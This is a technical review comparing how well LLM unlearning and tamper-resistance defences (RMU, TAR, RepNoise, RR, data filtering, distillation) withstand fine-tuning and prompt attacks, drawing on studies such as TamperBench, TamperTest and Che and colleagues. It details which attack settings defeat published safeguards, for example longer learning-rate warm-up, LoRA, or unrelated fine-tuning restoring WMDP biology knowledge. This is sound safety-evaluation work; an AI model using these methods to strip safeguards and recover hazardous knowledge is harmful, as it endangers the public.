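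In most other pairs the starting points differ, which makes the results hard to interpret. On cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR started at 20.2%, and adding MCU raised this to 25.9%. The version with MCU would therefore show a smaller recovery even if both ended at the same score. To address this, the paper also compares the models at equal forgetting. It saves both after every pass through the training data, attacks each saved copy separately, and matches copies that had almost the same accuracy before the attack and similar losses on ordinary text.

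| Subject | Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 |

MCU still helps. With equal starting points, the post-attack score and recovery must rank the methods in the same order. Other comparisons could use this design, but it takes far more compute because each saved copy must be attacked separately. The paper used it for only this pair of methods and left out the version with SAM, MCU's closest rival.

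The differences are also uncertain because the question sets are small. The held-out fifth has about 41 questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is less noisy than counting right and wrong answers, but a gap of 3 or 4 points could still be due to chance. The number of components to delete was also tuned partly on accuracy after relearning, the same quantity the test measures. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 24.3% when MCU deleted four components and 36.7% when it deleted two, and the second figure is worse than the result without MCU. However, MCU also reduced recovery on all three subjects in two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

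*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes a different approach and discards the old weights. It first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions on unlabelled pre-training text. This is distillation. The training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's predictions $p_\theta$ are from those of the unlearned model, $p_U$:

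$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_U(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A randomly initialised network trained to imitate an unlearned model's predictions does not learn knowledge that the model holds but never shows in them. This depends on starting from random weights. Training the original model to imitate one that never had the knowledge changes its behaviour but leaves the knowledge easy to relearn, whereas training a random network on the same predictions gives robust unlearning.

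Distillation made relearning much slower after GradDiff, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains a model towards uniform guesses on the forget set. The gain for RMU was smaller when the task was to forget arithmetic. A method's rank after distillation thus depends on how thoroughly it removes the unwanted knowledge from the model's predictions, and no longer on how well it hides that knowledge inside the network. Methods that do little more than suppress behaviour could move up the ranking. The drawback is that distillation requires training a new model, which takes more compute than the brief adjustment most unlearning methods need.

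### Models that never learned the material

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text on dangerous biology, so the models learned little or no hazardous knowledge in the first place. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspect terms, about 8% of the pre-training data. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, while a weaker one used a trained classifier in the last stage of training to keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

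The comparison included ordinary models protected after training by RR, which the paper calls circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand. This attack trains the model on the subject that the developers removed, so even a model with no knowledge of it should eventually learn it, given enough text. The result therefore measures how long it takes to teach the model the subject, not whether the model already had hidden knowledge of it.

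The ranking changes when the attacker puts the knowledge in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The filtered models could use the supplied text to answer. RR gave protection that filtering did not, presumably because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text from any source. Combining the two defences protects against both attacks. However, no defence in the study withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant text.

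Even a filtered model does not rank first under every attack. Filtering beats RR under fine-tuning but loses to it when the prompt contains the knowledge. Whether the second attack belongs in the suite depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It is irrelevant to whether a method removed knowledge from the weights, because the answers come from the prompt. But it may be the most realistic way to test whether the model could help someone who has the right papers but cannot understand them. In that test, a model with no hazardous knowledge can rank below one that has plenty.

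## How the settings of one attack change the result

Robustness tables often give each method a single score for fine-tuning, although the attack has many settings. The attacker chooses the training text, the number of steps, the number of examples per step, and whether to train all the weights or only a small added set, as LoRA does. The attacker also chooses the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each step, and may begin with a warm-up that raises it gradually from near zero. A random seed fixes the order of the examples. A method can withstand one combination of these settings and fail under another that differs in a single setting, so testing a few more combinations may change the ranking.

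### Re-testing two published defences

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025, first released in December 2024) re-tested two defences whose developers had reported strong resistance to fine-tuning. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's activations for harmful requests towards random noise. Its tests measure whether the model complies with such requests, so the results concern refusal rather than unlearning. TAR was tested in the version that removes hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so those results do concern unlearning. Qi and colleagues attacked the models that the developers had released, mostly with the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers claimed their defences could resist.

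The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the training examples. The original RepNoise test had kept them in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the developers' code, data and other settings, and ran each attack five times in different random orders. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two failed completely and one brought accuracy on WMDP biology back to about 45%. In the worst of five runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the original model's accuracy. Each published figure was a single result that fell within the wide range of the new ones.

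An attacker who can repeat a run needs only one success. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose method A ends at 26% accuracy after the attack in 70% of runs and at 62% in the other 30%, while method B always ends at 45%. A has the better (lower) mean, 36.8%. But five runs on A have an 83% chance of reaching 62% at least once, and the highest of the five averages about 56%, so B is the better choice against an attacker willing to try five times.

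Qi and colleagues then varied other settings, with these results:

| What they changed | RepNoise (refusal) | TAR (unlearning) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the examples | Worst run nearly matches the undefended model at two of three learning rates | Worst run exceeds 60% under all three attacks |
| Training software | Standard software breaks the defence more consistently than the developers' own | Standard software generally gives steadier, more successful attacks |
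| Learning-rate schedule | – | A longer warm-up and a later decline make the attack succeed consistently |
| Weights trained | – | LoRA largely breaks the defence, as the developers had also found |
| Training data | 100 harmless examples largely restore harmful answers | Biology text from the retain set largely restores accuracy |
| Question format | – | The first public version scores above 45% instead of near 25% |

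When Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss on a model trained with TAR, it jumped in the first few steps because the gradients there were extremely large. They suspect that these oversized updates damage the model and keep the attack from recovering the knowledge. With a longer warm-up, the first updates are small and the loss falls smoothly towards zero. The oversized updates may also explain why the attacker's loss stayed high for 1,000 steps in the TAR paper's own test. TAR seems to have left much of the knowledge in the weights and made ordinary fine-tuning unstable, which an attacker can correct with a longer warm-up.

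The retain-set result supports this, because general biology text could hardly teach the model enough to raise its accuracy from chance to near the original level.

RepNoise also had a problem in its test code, where three quarters of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. The developers had reported the sensitivity to seeds themselves, in an appendix of *Representation Noising* (2024). The defence survived three passes through the attack data with one seed, but failed after one pass with another seed at the same learning rate. The main results all used one standard seed.

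TAR's developers accepted much of the criticism. In a revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they explain that a software fault had overridden their random seeds, so the tests used only example orders already used in training. They also found hazardous text in their retain data, which had caused the weakness to a changed question format. After correcting both problems, they confirm that results vary at 1,000 steps but report consistent resistance for 500 steps under nearly all their attacks. Qi and colleagues cite the original claim as resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

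The revised paper runs 26 fine-tuning attacks on each method, with three seeds each. On WMDP biology, mean accuracy after the attacks is 35.2% for TAR, 61.3% for LLMU, 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the original model. TAR is the most robust by a wide margin, but it also lowers accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7% on the MMLU subjects it should preserve. LLMU is slightly more robust than RMU in all three WMDP subjects, but both end up so close to the original model that their order hardly matters. By contrast, Doshi and Stickland found RMU more robust than LLMU against prompts on Llama-3-8B.

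A method's mean score over a suite of attacks depends heavily on which attacks the developers chose. Qi and colleagues point out that in the original suite, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same text, and only two used LoRA, which broke TAR. Suppose the two LoRA attacks bring a method to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 30%, for a mean of 32.5%. A method that ends at 65% under all 28 attacks has twice that mean, but both methods give the same protection against an attacker who can use LoRA because their worst cases are the same.

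The attacks in a test suite can also influence how a defence is built. TAR's developers found that attacks alternating between hazardous and harmless text broke earlier versions, so they added this kind of attack to the training. The score under the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the mean over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 are of this kind, and they account for about two points of the 9.7-point drop in the mean, so most of the benefit carried over to other settings. That is encouraging, but the developers found this weakness by searching, and others may remain.

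### Searching the settings separately for each model

One remedy is to let a program look for the most damaging settings. *TamperBench* does this for 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. It covers nine tampering attacks:

- Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as a customer might, with full-weight training or LoRA.
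- Three fine-tune it on harmful answers, using full-weight training, LoRA or a French translation.
- Three fine-tune it on harmful answers combined with a jailbreak prompt.
- One leaves the weights alone and optimises the vectors that represent the prompt.

The program runs 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, or about 6,700 fine-tuning runs in total. It uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next learning rate, learning-rate schedule, number of steps (up to 1,024) and chat format, as well as the size of the added weights for LoRA. The attack on prompt vectors takes seven to eight times as much compute per run, so its settings are fixed.

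The evaluators measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They discard any trial that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its starting value, and report the most harmful of the remaining trials. Without this limit, the search can select models that comply with every request but answer few knowledge questions correctly. In one case, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

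Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. One of the three attacks with jailbreak prompts was the most damaging, with the highest score, on 14 of the 21 models. Short trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

*TamperBench* summarises each model by its worst case and by its mean over the malicious attacks. The mean indicates how much an attacker would have to search to find an attack that works. The following scores are for the undefended Llama model and two defended versions. CRL (contrastive representation learning) pulls the activations for harmful prompts close together so that the model cannot answer them in detail. The second judge is a smaller model trained to imitate StrongREJECT scores.

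| Model | Worst case | Mean, main judge | Mean, second judge | MMLU-Pro before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | – | 0.41 | about 18% |

Switching between the two summaries does not reverse the order of these models. TAR comes first by worst case and by the second judge's mean, and CRL is level with the undefended model or slightly better. The choice of summary and judge affects the size of TAR's lead much more than its rank.

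TAR also leads partly because it makes the model less capable. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so it rules out attacks that damage a model but does not penalise a defence that had already damaged it. A less capable model gives less specific and less convincing harmful answers, which lowers its StrongREJECT score. *TamperBench* finds the same effect in small models, which look more resistant than large ones although they refuse about as often. TAR does have some real effect, since the model defended with it refuses 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

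A separate experiment tested another implementation of TAR and a defence called Booster against a strong and a weak version of one attack. Booster limits how much a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning helps the attacker. The weak attack had at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. The evaluators tuned each defence against the weak attack, which reduced Booster's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, all versions of both defences scored at least 0.82. Booster would therefore have looked excellent if only the weak attack had been used, but no more useful than TAR under the strong one.

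The result also depends on which settings are searched. In another test with LoRA, adding more optimisers to the search did not make the attack stronger, but raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best score from about 0.63 to 0.70. The main search fixes the number of examples at 1,350, so its worst case could probably be higher.

All these scores measure refusal, and correlations in *TamperBench* suggest that tampering affects refusal and hazardous knowledge differently. Across 48 pairs of model and attack, changes in WMDP accuracy correlated with changes in general ability, while changes in harmfulness were largely independent of ability. The paper's ranking of models is therefore weak evidence about unlearning. Evaluators could still apply its protocol to unlearning by giving every method the same number of trials, limiting the loss of utility, and reporting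 both the worst case and the mean. They would also need a control for attack text that teaches the answers, such as Deeb and Roger's held-out facts.

### The attacker's budget and curves that cross

Even a thorough search needs a limit. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to burglary ratings for safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about resistance to fine-tuning needs a similar limit, which developers usually state in steps. TAR's revision from 5,000 steps to 500 is consistent with a broader gap between what developers claim and what outside testers find. *TamperBench* cites a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues for this gap.

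Steps are an imprecise unit because the number of examples per step varies. An attack of 500 steps processes 32,000 examples at 64 per step, but only 4,000 at eight per step. Dollar costs are easier to compare. An undated forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents each. At that price, a 500-step attack costs $10, and a search over 40 such attacks costs $400. For a small model, trying many settings can therefore cost more than one very long run, but neither expense would stop a determined attacker. The post notes that nobody has rigorously studied how these costs grow with model size.

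Two unlearning methods can swap places in a robustness ranking as the attack budget grows. The numbers in this invented example are percent accuracy on a WMDP-style test as the attack proceeds.

| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average over the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method V | 27 | 40 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 42.3 |
| Method W | 26 | 27 | 29 | 42 | 58 | 63 | 40.1 |

V starts to fail immediately but then levels off, while W resists the attack for 200 steps and then fails sharply. If accuracy changes evenly between measurements, the curves cross at about 320 steps, so W is more robust than V to a 300-step attack but less robust to a 400-step one. An evaluator who measured only at 500 steps would find V ahead by 17 points and miss W's early advantage.

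Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose measuring the whole path. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps and test it every 100. At step $t$, safety is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP biology, and capability is the mean accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral adds up the product of the two:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the path, with the integral divided by $T$. If V and W both keep a capability of 0.6, V scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.423) = 0.346 and W scores 0.359, so W ranks higher. This order depends on when the evaluator stops the attack. If it continues to 1,000 steps and neither accuracy changes further, the average accuracies become about 44% for V and 52% for W, and V ranks higher. The integral uses information that an end-point score leaves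 out, but the evaluator still has to choose an attack budget.

A deliberate attacker cares less about the average than about the best copy of the model obtained along the way. Let $s(A,c,t)$ be the score of method $A$ after $t$ steps with settings $c$. The worst case within a budget of $b$ steps per run is then

$$R(A,b)=\max_{c}\ \max_{t\le b}\ s(A,c,t)$$

The second maximum matters because the last copy of the model may not be the most dangerous. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety sometimes recovered for a while during the attack. Plotting $R$ against $b$ would show which method is best at each budget without ranking the methods in a single order.

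*TamperTest*'s comparison of eleven models also shows how much the treatment of capability affects the ranking. The Llama model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, an undefended Llama 0.316, one with representation rerouting 0.297, and one with TAR 0.145, the lowest of the eleven. *TamperBench* had found TAR the most resistant of the models in its table. TAR's average safety in *TamperTest* was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The safety figure corresponds to 8.3% accuracy on four-choice questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

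Multiplying by capability stops a broken model from getting credit for safety, but it also penalises the defence for damage done by the attack. If fine-tuning ruins the model, the attacker gains nothing, and *TamperBench* would discard that trial as a failed attack. TAR's developers likewise argue that preserving the model's abilities during tampering is the attacker's responsibility. It would be fairer to penalise the defence only for abilities lost before the attack and count later losses against the attacker.

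Dahlgren and Muhamed report that their rankings are stable across four sets of attack data. However, they used only one learning rate, and they varied the number of examples per step for only one model, the undefended Llama. Reducing that number from eight to four lowered the model's score by 0.022, which is more than the difference between its score and that of either the version with latent adversarial training or the version with representation rerouting. The test supports ranking TAR last under this measure, but not the order of the other three models.

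A real example of crossing curves comes from refusal training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Their attack edits the weights to remove a direction associated with refusal, and it has 96 possible settings. A harmful request counts as answered if any of the settings tried works. With one random setting, the attack succeeded on 4% of requests for SEAM and 13% for TAR. With 20 settings the figures were 49% and 52%, and with all 96 they were 96% and 68%. (Another table in the paper gives 62% for TAR, which leaves the order the same.)

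TAR therefore looks weaker than SEAM under a small random search but much stronger under a full one. This reversal also depends on how well the attacker chooses settings. Kuo and colleagues first tested settings on separate requests and picked the most promising one. It succeeded on 84% of requests for SEAM and 30% for TAR, so SEAM was already the weaker defence at the first attempt.

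## Eight methods under eleven attacks on the same models

When one study ranks unlearning methods under prompt attacks and another ranks them under tampering attacks, the rankings are hard to compare because the studies usually also differ in base model, tuning and scoring. Running both kinds of attack on the same models removes those differences. Łucki and colleagues did this for two unlearning methods, and Che and colleagues did it for eight in a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

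Each method was applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove the hazardous biology knowledge that WMDP tests. Seven are familiar: GradDiff, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training (RMU+LAT), RepNoise, ELM, RR and TAR. The eighth, PB&J (PullBack & proJect), looks for projections of the activations that damage performance on the forget set as much as possible while barely changing the model's outputs on a broad retain set. RepNoise and RR were originally designed to defend refusal behaviour, but here their task was to remove knowledge, so the results concern unlearning.

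Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints, or copies, of each model at even intervals during unlearning. That gave them 64 models, and a public version of TAR brought the total to 65. They ran eleven attacks on all 65.

| Attack | Kind | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Prompt, white-box | Adds a string found with gradients |
| AutoPrompt | Prompt, white-box | Adds a string found with an older gradient search |
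| BEAST | Prompt | Adds a string built from tokens the model finds likely |
| PAIR | Prompt, black-box | Adds a string that a second model writes and revises |
| Handwritten prompt | Prompt, black-box | Adds a fixed opening |
| Embedding attack | Tampering | Shifts the vectors that represent part of the prompt |
| Latent attack | Tampering | Shifts the activations at layer 5 |
| Pruning | Tampering | Deletes the 15% of weights that matter least |
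| Benign fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains a small added set of weights (LoRA) on Wikipedia text |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains added weights on biology text |
| Full fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains all the weights on biology text |

The biology text came from either the forget set or the retain set. Che and colleagues also tried translations and prompts with many solved examples, but left them out because they consistently failed. That is a little surprising, since translations and few-shot prompts had worked best in ten of Doshi and Stickland's twelve cases.

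Every attack is universal, meaning that one string or one change to the model has to work for all questions. It therefore cannot simply push the model towards the correct letter for each question. Che and colleagues prepared every attack except the fine-tuning ones on 64 WMDP questions that they kept out of the test.

A universal prompt can still raise accuracy without recovering forgotten knowledge. The best prompt attack raised the original model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, although that model had forgotten nothing. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes a stronger objection, that an optimised prompt can give the model new information about the forget set. Its example is the enhanced GCG attack by Łucki and colleagues, who fitted 100 tokens to fewer than ten questions. Such a string probably could not hold the answers to a thousand other questions,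 but it could make guessing easier, so some of the 24 points that the attack gained on RMU may not be recovered knowledge.

### The unlearning score

A method can score well on forgetting by ruining the model. To allow for this, Che and colleagues subtract the loss of utility from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M')=\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-W(\text{rand})}$$

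$M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, and $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. $W(\text{rand})$ is 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing. The utility $U$ is a weighted average of scores on three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, are multiple-choice tests and count for a quarter each. MT-Bench counts for half because it requires long answers and so also measures whether the model can write. The score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that guesses on hazardous biology and has lost no utility.

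For GradDiff, accuracy on WMDP fell by 0.45, from 0.70 to 0.25, and utility fell by about 0.38, from about 0.65 to 0.28. The difference between the two losses, divided by the WMDP loss, gives a score of about 0.16. The paper reports 0.17, calculated from unrounded figures. TAR scored 0.09. The other six methods scored between 0.73 and 0.96, with RR highest and ELM just behind.

Nearly all of the damage to GradDiff and TAR shows up in MT-Bench, where their scores fell from 0.78 to 0.13 and 0.12, respectively. The lowest possible score is 0.10. Che and colleagues read some of the outputs and concluded that both models often struggled to produce fluent text. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice tests would have missed most of this damage. If $U$ were the plain average of MMLU and AGIEval, GradDiff would score about 0.77 and TAR about 0.71, compared with 0.78 for RMU+LAT.

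### Two orders for the same eight methods

For each method, Che and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. The table gives that checkpoint's percentage accuracy on WMDP biology before any attack, under the most successful prompt attack, and under the most successful tampering attack. The ranks are based on the scores, and 1 is the most robust.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Rank | Best tampering attack | Rank |
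|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 1 | 67 | 7 |
| RR | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 2 | 66 | 6 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 4 | 65 | 5 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 5 | 64 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 6 | 57 | 2 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 7 | 71 | 8 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 8 | 64 | 3.5 |
| Original model | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | – | 71 | – |

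GradDiff is the most robust method against prompt attacks but second to last against tampering, while RMU ranks sixth against prompt attacks and second against tampering. ELM had the lowest accuracy before the attacks, but the best tampering attack restored its accuracy to the original model's level. The ranking before any attack is roughly the reverse of the ranking under tampering, with a rank correlation of about −0.6.

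The rank correlation between the two best-attack columns is about −0.16, so the prompt ranking is almost no help in predicting the tampering ranking. The paper does not report this correlation, which is calculated here from the rounded scores in the table.

Repeating the calculation with recovery, the gain over each model's score before the attack, gives about +0.31. The change comes entirely from the prompt ranking. Tampering raised scores by 8 to 47 points, so it matters little whether a model started at 25% or 32%, and the tampering order stays the same except that RMU+LAT moves just ahead of PB&J. Under prompt attacks, five of the eight methods gained only 1 or 2 points, less than the differences between their starting scores, so subtracting those scores changes their order. GradDiff and RR led the prompt ranking partly because they started low. Ranked by recovery, they tie for fourth,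 closer to their poor positions under tampering. GradDiff's move alone accounts for about three quarters of the change in the result.

We can't conclude much from the sign of either number. Two random orders of eight methods typically have a rank correlation within about 0.38 of zero, so both results could have arisen by chance. If the eight methods are a sample of all the methods somebody might build, a rough 95% interval around −0.16 runs from −0.8 to +0.6. Leaving out one method can also change the correlation a lot, to −0.58 without ELM or +0.05 without GradDiff.

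GradDiff and TAR could reasonably be left out, since nobody would release a model that cannot write. Across the remaining six methods, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.23 on post-attack scores and about +0.06 on recovery. Including broken models therefore does not fully explain why the rankings disagree, though six methods are even weaker evidence than eight.

### Which differences are large enough to trust

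Several scores in the table are nearly equal. With about 1,200 test questions, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of just under 2 points if their errors are independent, so only gaps of about 4 points or more are worth taking seriously.

The eight methods form 28 pairs. In 16 of them, the gap is smaller than 4 points under the best prompt attack, the best tampering attack or both. In the other 12, the gap is at least 4 points under both attacks. Nine of these 12 pairs keep the same order under both. ELM is behind in six of the nine, so its weakness hardly depends on the kind of attack. The remaining three pairs swap places, and all three include RMU, which does worse than GradDiff, RR and RepNoise under prompts but better under tampering.

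The firm evidence for a reversal therefore depends on RMU, and RMU's second place under tampering is open to doubt. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested a public RMU version of the same base model. Fine-tuning it on GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics, raised accuracy on WMDP biology from 28.1% to 69.5%, while MMLU fell by about 3 points. The best tampering attack in the comparison by Che and colleagues got RMU to only 57%. If their RMU model also reached 69.5% under the GSM8K attack and nothing else changed, RMU would drop to seventh under tampering, all three clear reversals would disappear, and the rank correlation would rise from −0.16 to about +0.08. That ranking wouldn't be fair either, because the extra attack might also raise accuracy for the other methods, but it shows how much one more attack can change the results.

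GradDiff's high score under tampering has a different problem, which is that fine-tuning may repair general damage to a model. In the same post, fine-tuning on GSM8K raised a GradDiff model's score on WMDP biology from 26.4% to 54.1%, but it also raised its MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%. That model had been too damaged to answer questions of any kind, and the further training seems to have repaired it. The GradDiff model in the eight-method comparison still scored 52% on MMLU before tampering, so it had less to repair, but it had lost its fluency, and some of its 42-point gain may reflect a general recovery. This doesn't affect a ranking by danger, because the attacker gets the knowledge either way, but it matters if the ranking is meant to show which methods hid the knowledge.

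The way Che and colleagues trained the models may also have affected the order. To follow the original papers, they used LoRA for GradDiff, ELM and RR and changed the model's own weights for the other five. The three LoRA methods rank last under tampering, which would happen 1 time in 56 if the ranks were random. Such patterns are easy to find after the fact, and RR is only 1 point behind RepNoise, but Hu and colleagues had also found that unlearning with LoRA is easier to undo. A full-weight version of RR might rank higher with the same loss.

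Some of the best-attack scores probably slightly understate the worst case, because Che and colleagues averaged the fine-tuning results over the two kinds of biology text and generally averaged the runs of each gradient-based prompt attack. For example, tampering raised TAR's reported score by 8 points, to 36%, but one of nine individual fine-tuning runs raised it by more than 10 points. Using maxima instead of averages would still leave TAR in first place, but it could easily change the order of methods that are 1 or 2 points apart.

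Che and colleagues point out that all eight methods started from one 8-billion-parameter model, and other models may behave differently. Fan and colleagues later compared more methods, but on the same base model.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

Most of the scores after tampering are close to the original model's 70%, so the methods' ranking matters less than their general failure. Every method except TAR ended at 57% or higher. Even for RMU, the most robust of the fluent models, the best tampering attack restored about 70% of the original model's knowledge, measured from the 25% expected by guessing.

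The fine-tuning attacks also needed little compute. One full-weight run of a single step on 64 passages from the retain set raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Because the passages covered only general biology, most of that gain must have come from knowledge the model still had. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 passes through the model to find its adversarial strings, and it recovered far less.

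Che and colleagues describe all their fine-tuning runs as at most 16 steps on at most 128 passages, but their list of settings includes four runs of 25 or 50 steps on 400 passages. The headline claim that 16 steps suffice therefore applies to the shorter runs.

TAR was the exception, but Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable because the model had so little general ability left. That judgement is fair for someone choosing a model to release, but harsh on TAR as a defence against fine-tuning. GradDiff was just as badly damaged and recovered to 67%, so damage alone evidently does not make a model hard to retrain.

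### What the attacks have in common

If eleven attacks exploit the same few weaknesses, an evaluator might get away with running only some of them. Che and colleagues looked for such common structure with principal component analysis, using the gain $A_{ij}$ of model $i$ under attack $j$. They subtracted each attack's average gain and gave more weight to better unlearned models:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\sqrt{S_i}\,\big(A_{ij}-\bar A_j\big)$$

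Here $S_i$ is the model's unlearning score. Three components explained 89% of the variation across the 65 models. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025), one of the paper's lead researchers, took this as some evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms in the models.

The percentage sounds stronger than it is. The procedure they describe does not put the attacks on a common scale, so attacks with widely varying gains dominate the total. Suppose that eleven attacks were completely unrelated, but that gains varied with a standard deviation of 15 points under two of them and 3 points under the other nine. Three components would then explain

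$$\frac{2\times 15^2+3^2}{2\times 15^2+9\times 3^2}=\frac{459}{531}\approx 86\%$$

of the variation, with no common mechanism at all. In the real data, fine-tuning produced far larger gains than prompts did, so part of the 89% probably has this explanation.

The direct correlations between attacks are better evidence. Across the 65 models, the gains under different prompt attacks correlate at 0.78 to 0.97. Prompt attacks seem to succeed and fail on much the same models, whether the prompts come from gradient-based search, another model or a person. Tampering attacks generally correlate more weakly, both with one another and with prompt attacks.

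Che and colleagues also grouped the attacks by these correlations, and attacks that work in similar ways mostly ended up together. Pruning and benign fine-tuning, which change the weights without using any biology text, behaved like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology text differed from the rest, and they differed from each other more than prompt attacks did from latent attacks. An evaluator who runs only LoRA or only full fine-tuning could therefore miss a weakness the other would find.

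The first and largest component separates these same two fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. So even if three numbers describe a model's robustness well, they don't reduce to one. One method can score higher than another on one component and lower on a second, and ranking the two then requires deciding which component matters more.

The weighting also limits what the analysis can show about the order of methods. Each model counts in proportion to its unlearning score, so the reported RR model has more than ten times the influence of the reported TAR model. This is sensible for studying models that somebody might use, but it means that TAR, which has the most unusual profile (weak on fluency and strong against fine-tuning), has almost no effect on the result.

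### Predicting attacks that nobody has run

Developers of hosted models worry most about prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for these, because no unlearning method had trained against them, and asked whether the success of tampering attacks could predict how well the prompt attacks would work.

The embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning all correlated with the success of prompt attacks. The correlations look extremely significant by the usual test, but Che and colleagues warn against interpreting them that way. Eight checkpoints from one training run are not independent observations, so the 65 models provide much less information than 65 independent models would.

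On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology text (LoRA and full fine-tuning) recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover, since a model that showed little hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning would nearly always show as little or less under prompts.

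A harder test used a prompt attack belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, and only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with its success, though less strongly, and fine-tuning on biology text matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The five exceptions may be acceptable for an estimate, but they show that fine-tuning gives no proven upper bound on the prompt attack's success.

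How often the estimate holds also depends on how good the prompt attack is. Che and colleagues ran similar experiments on refusal with nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the standard prompt attacks on eight of the nine, but it generally did worse than Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Cascade's success still correlated with that of the tampering attacks. These results concern refusal, but there is no obvious reason why a multi-turn attack could not also beat a short fine-tuning run on an unlearned model.

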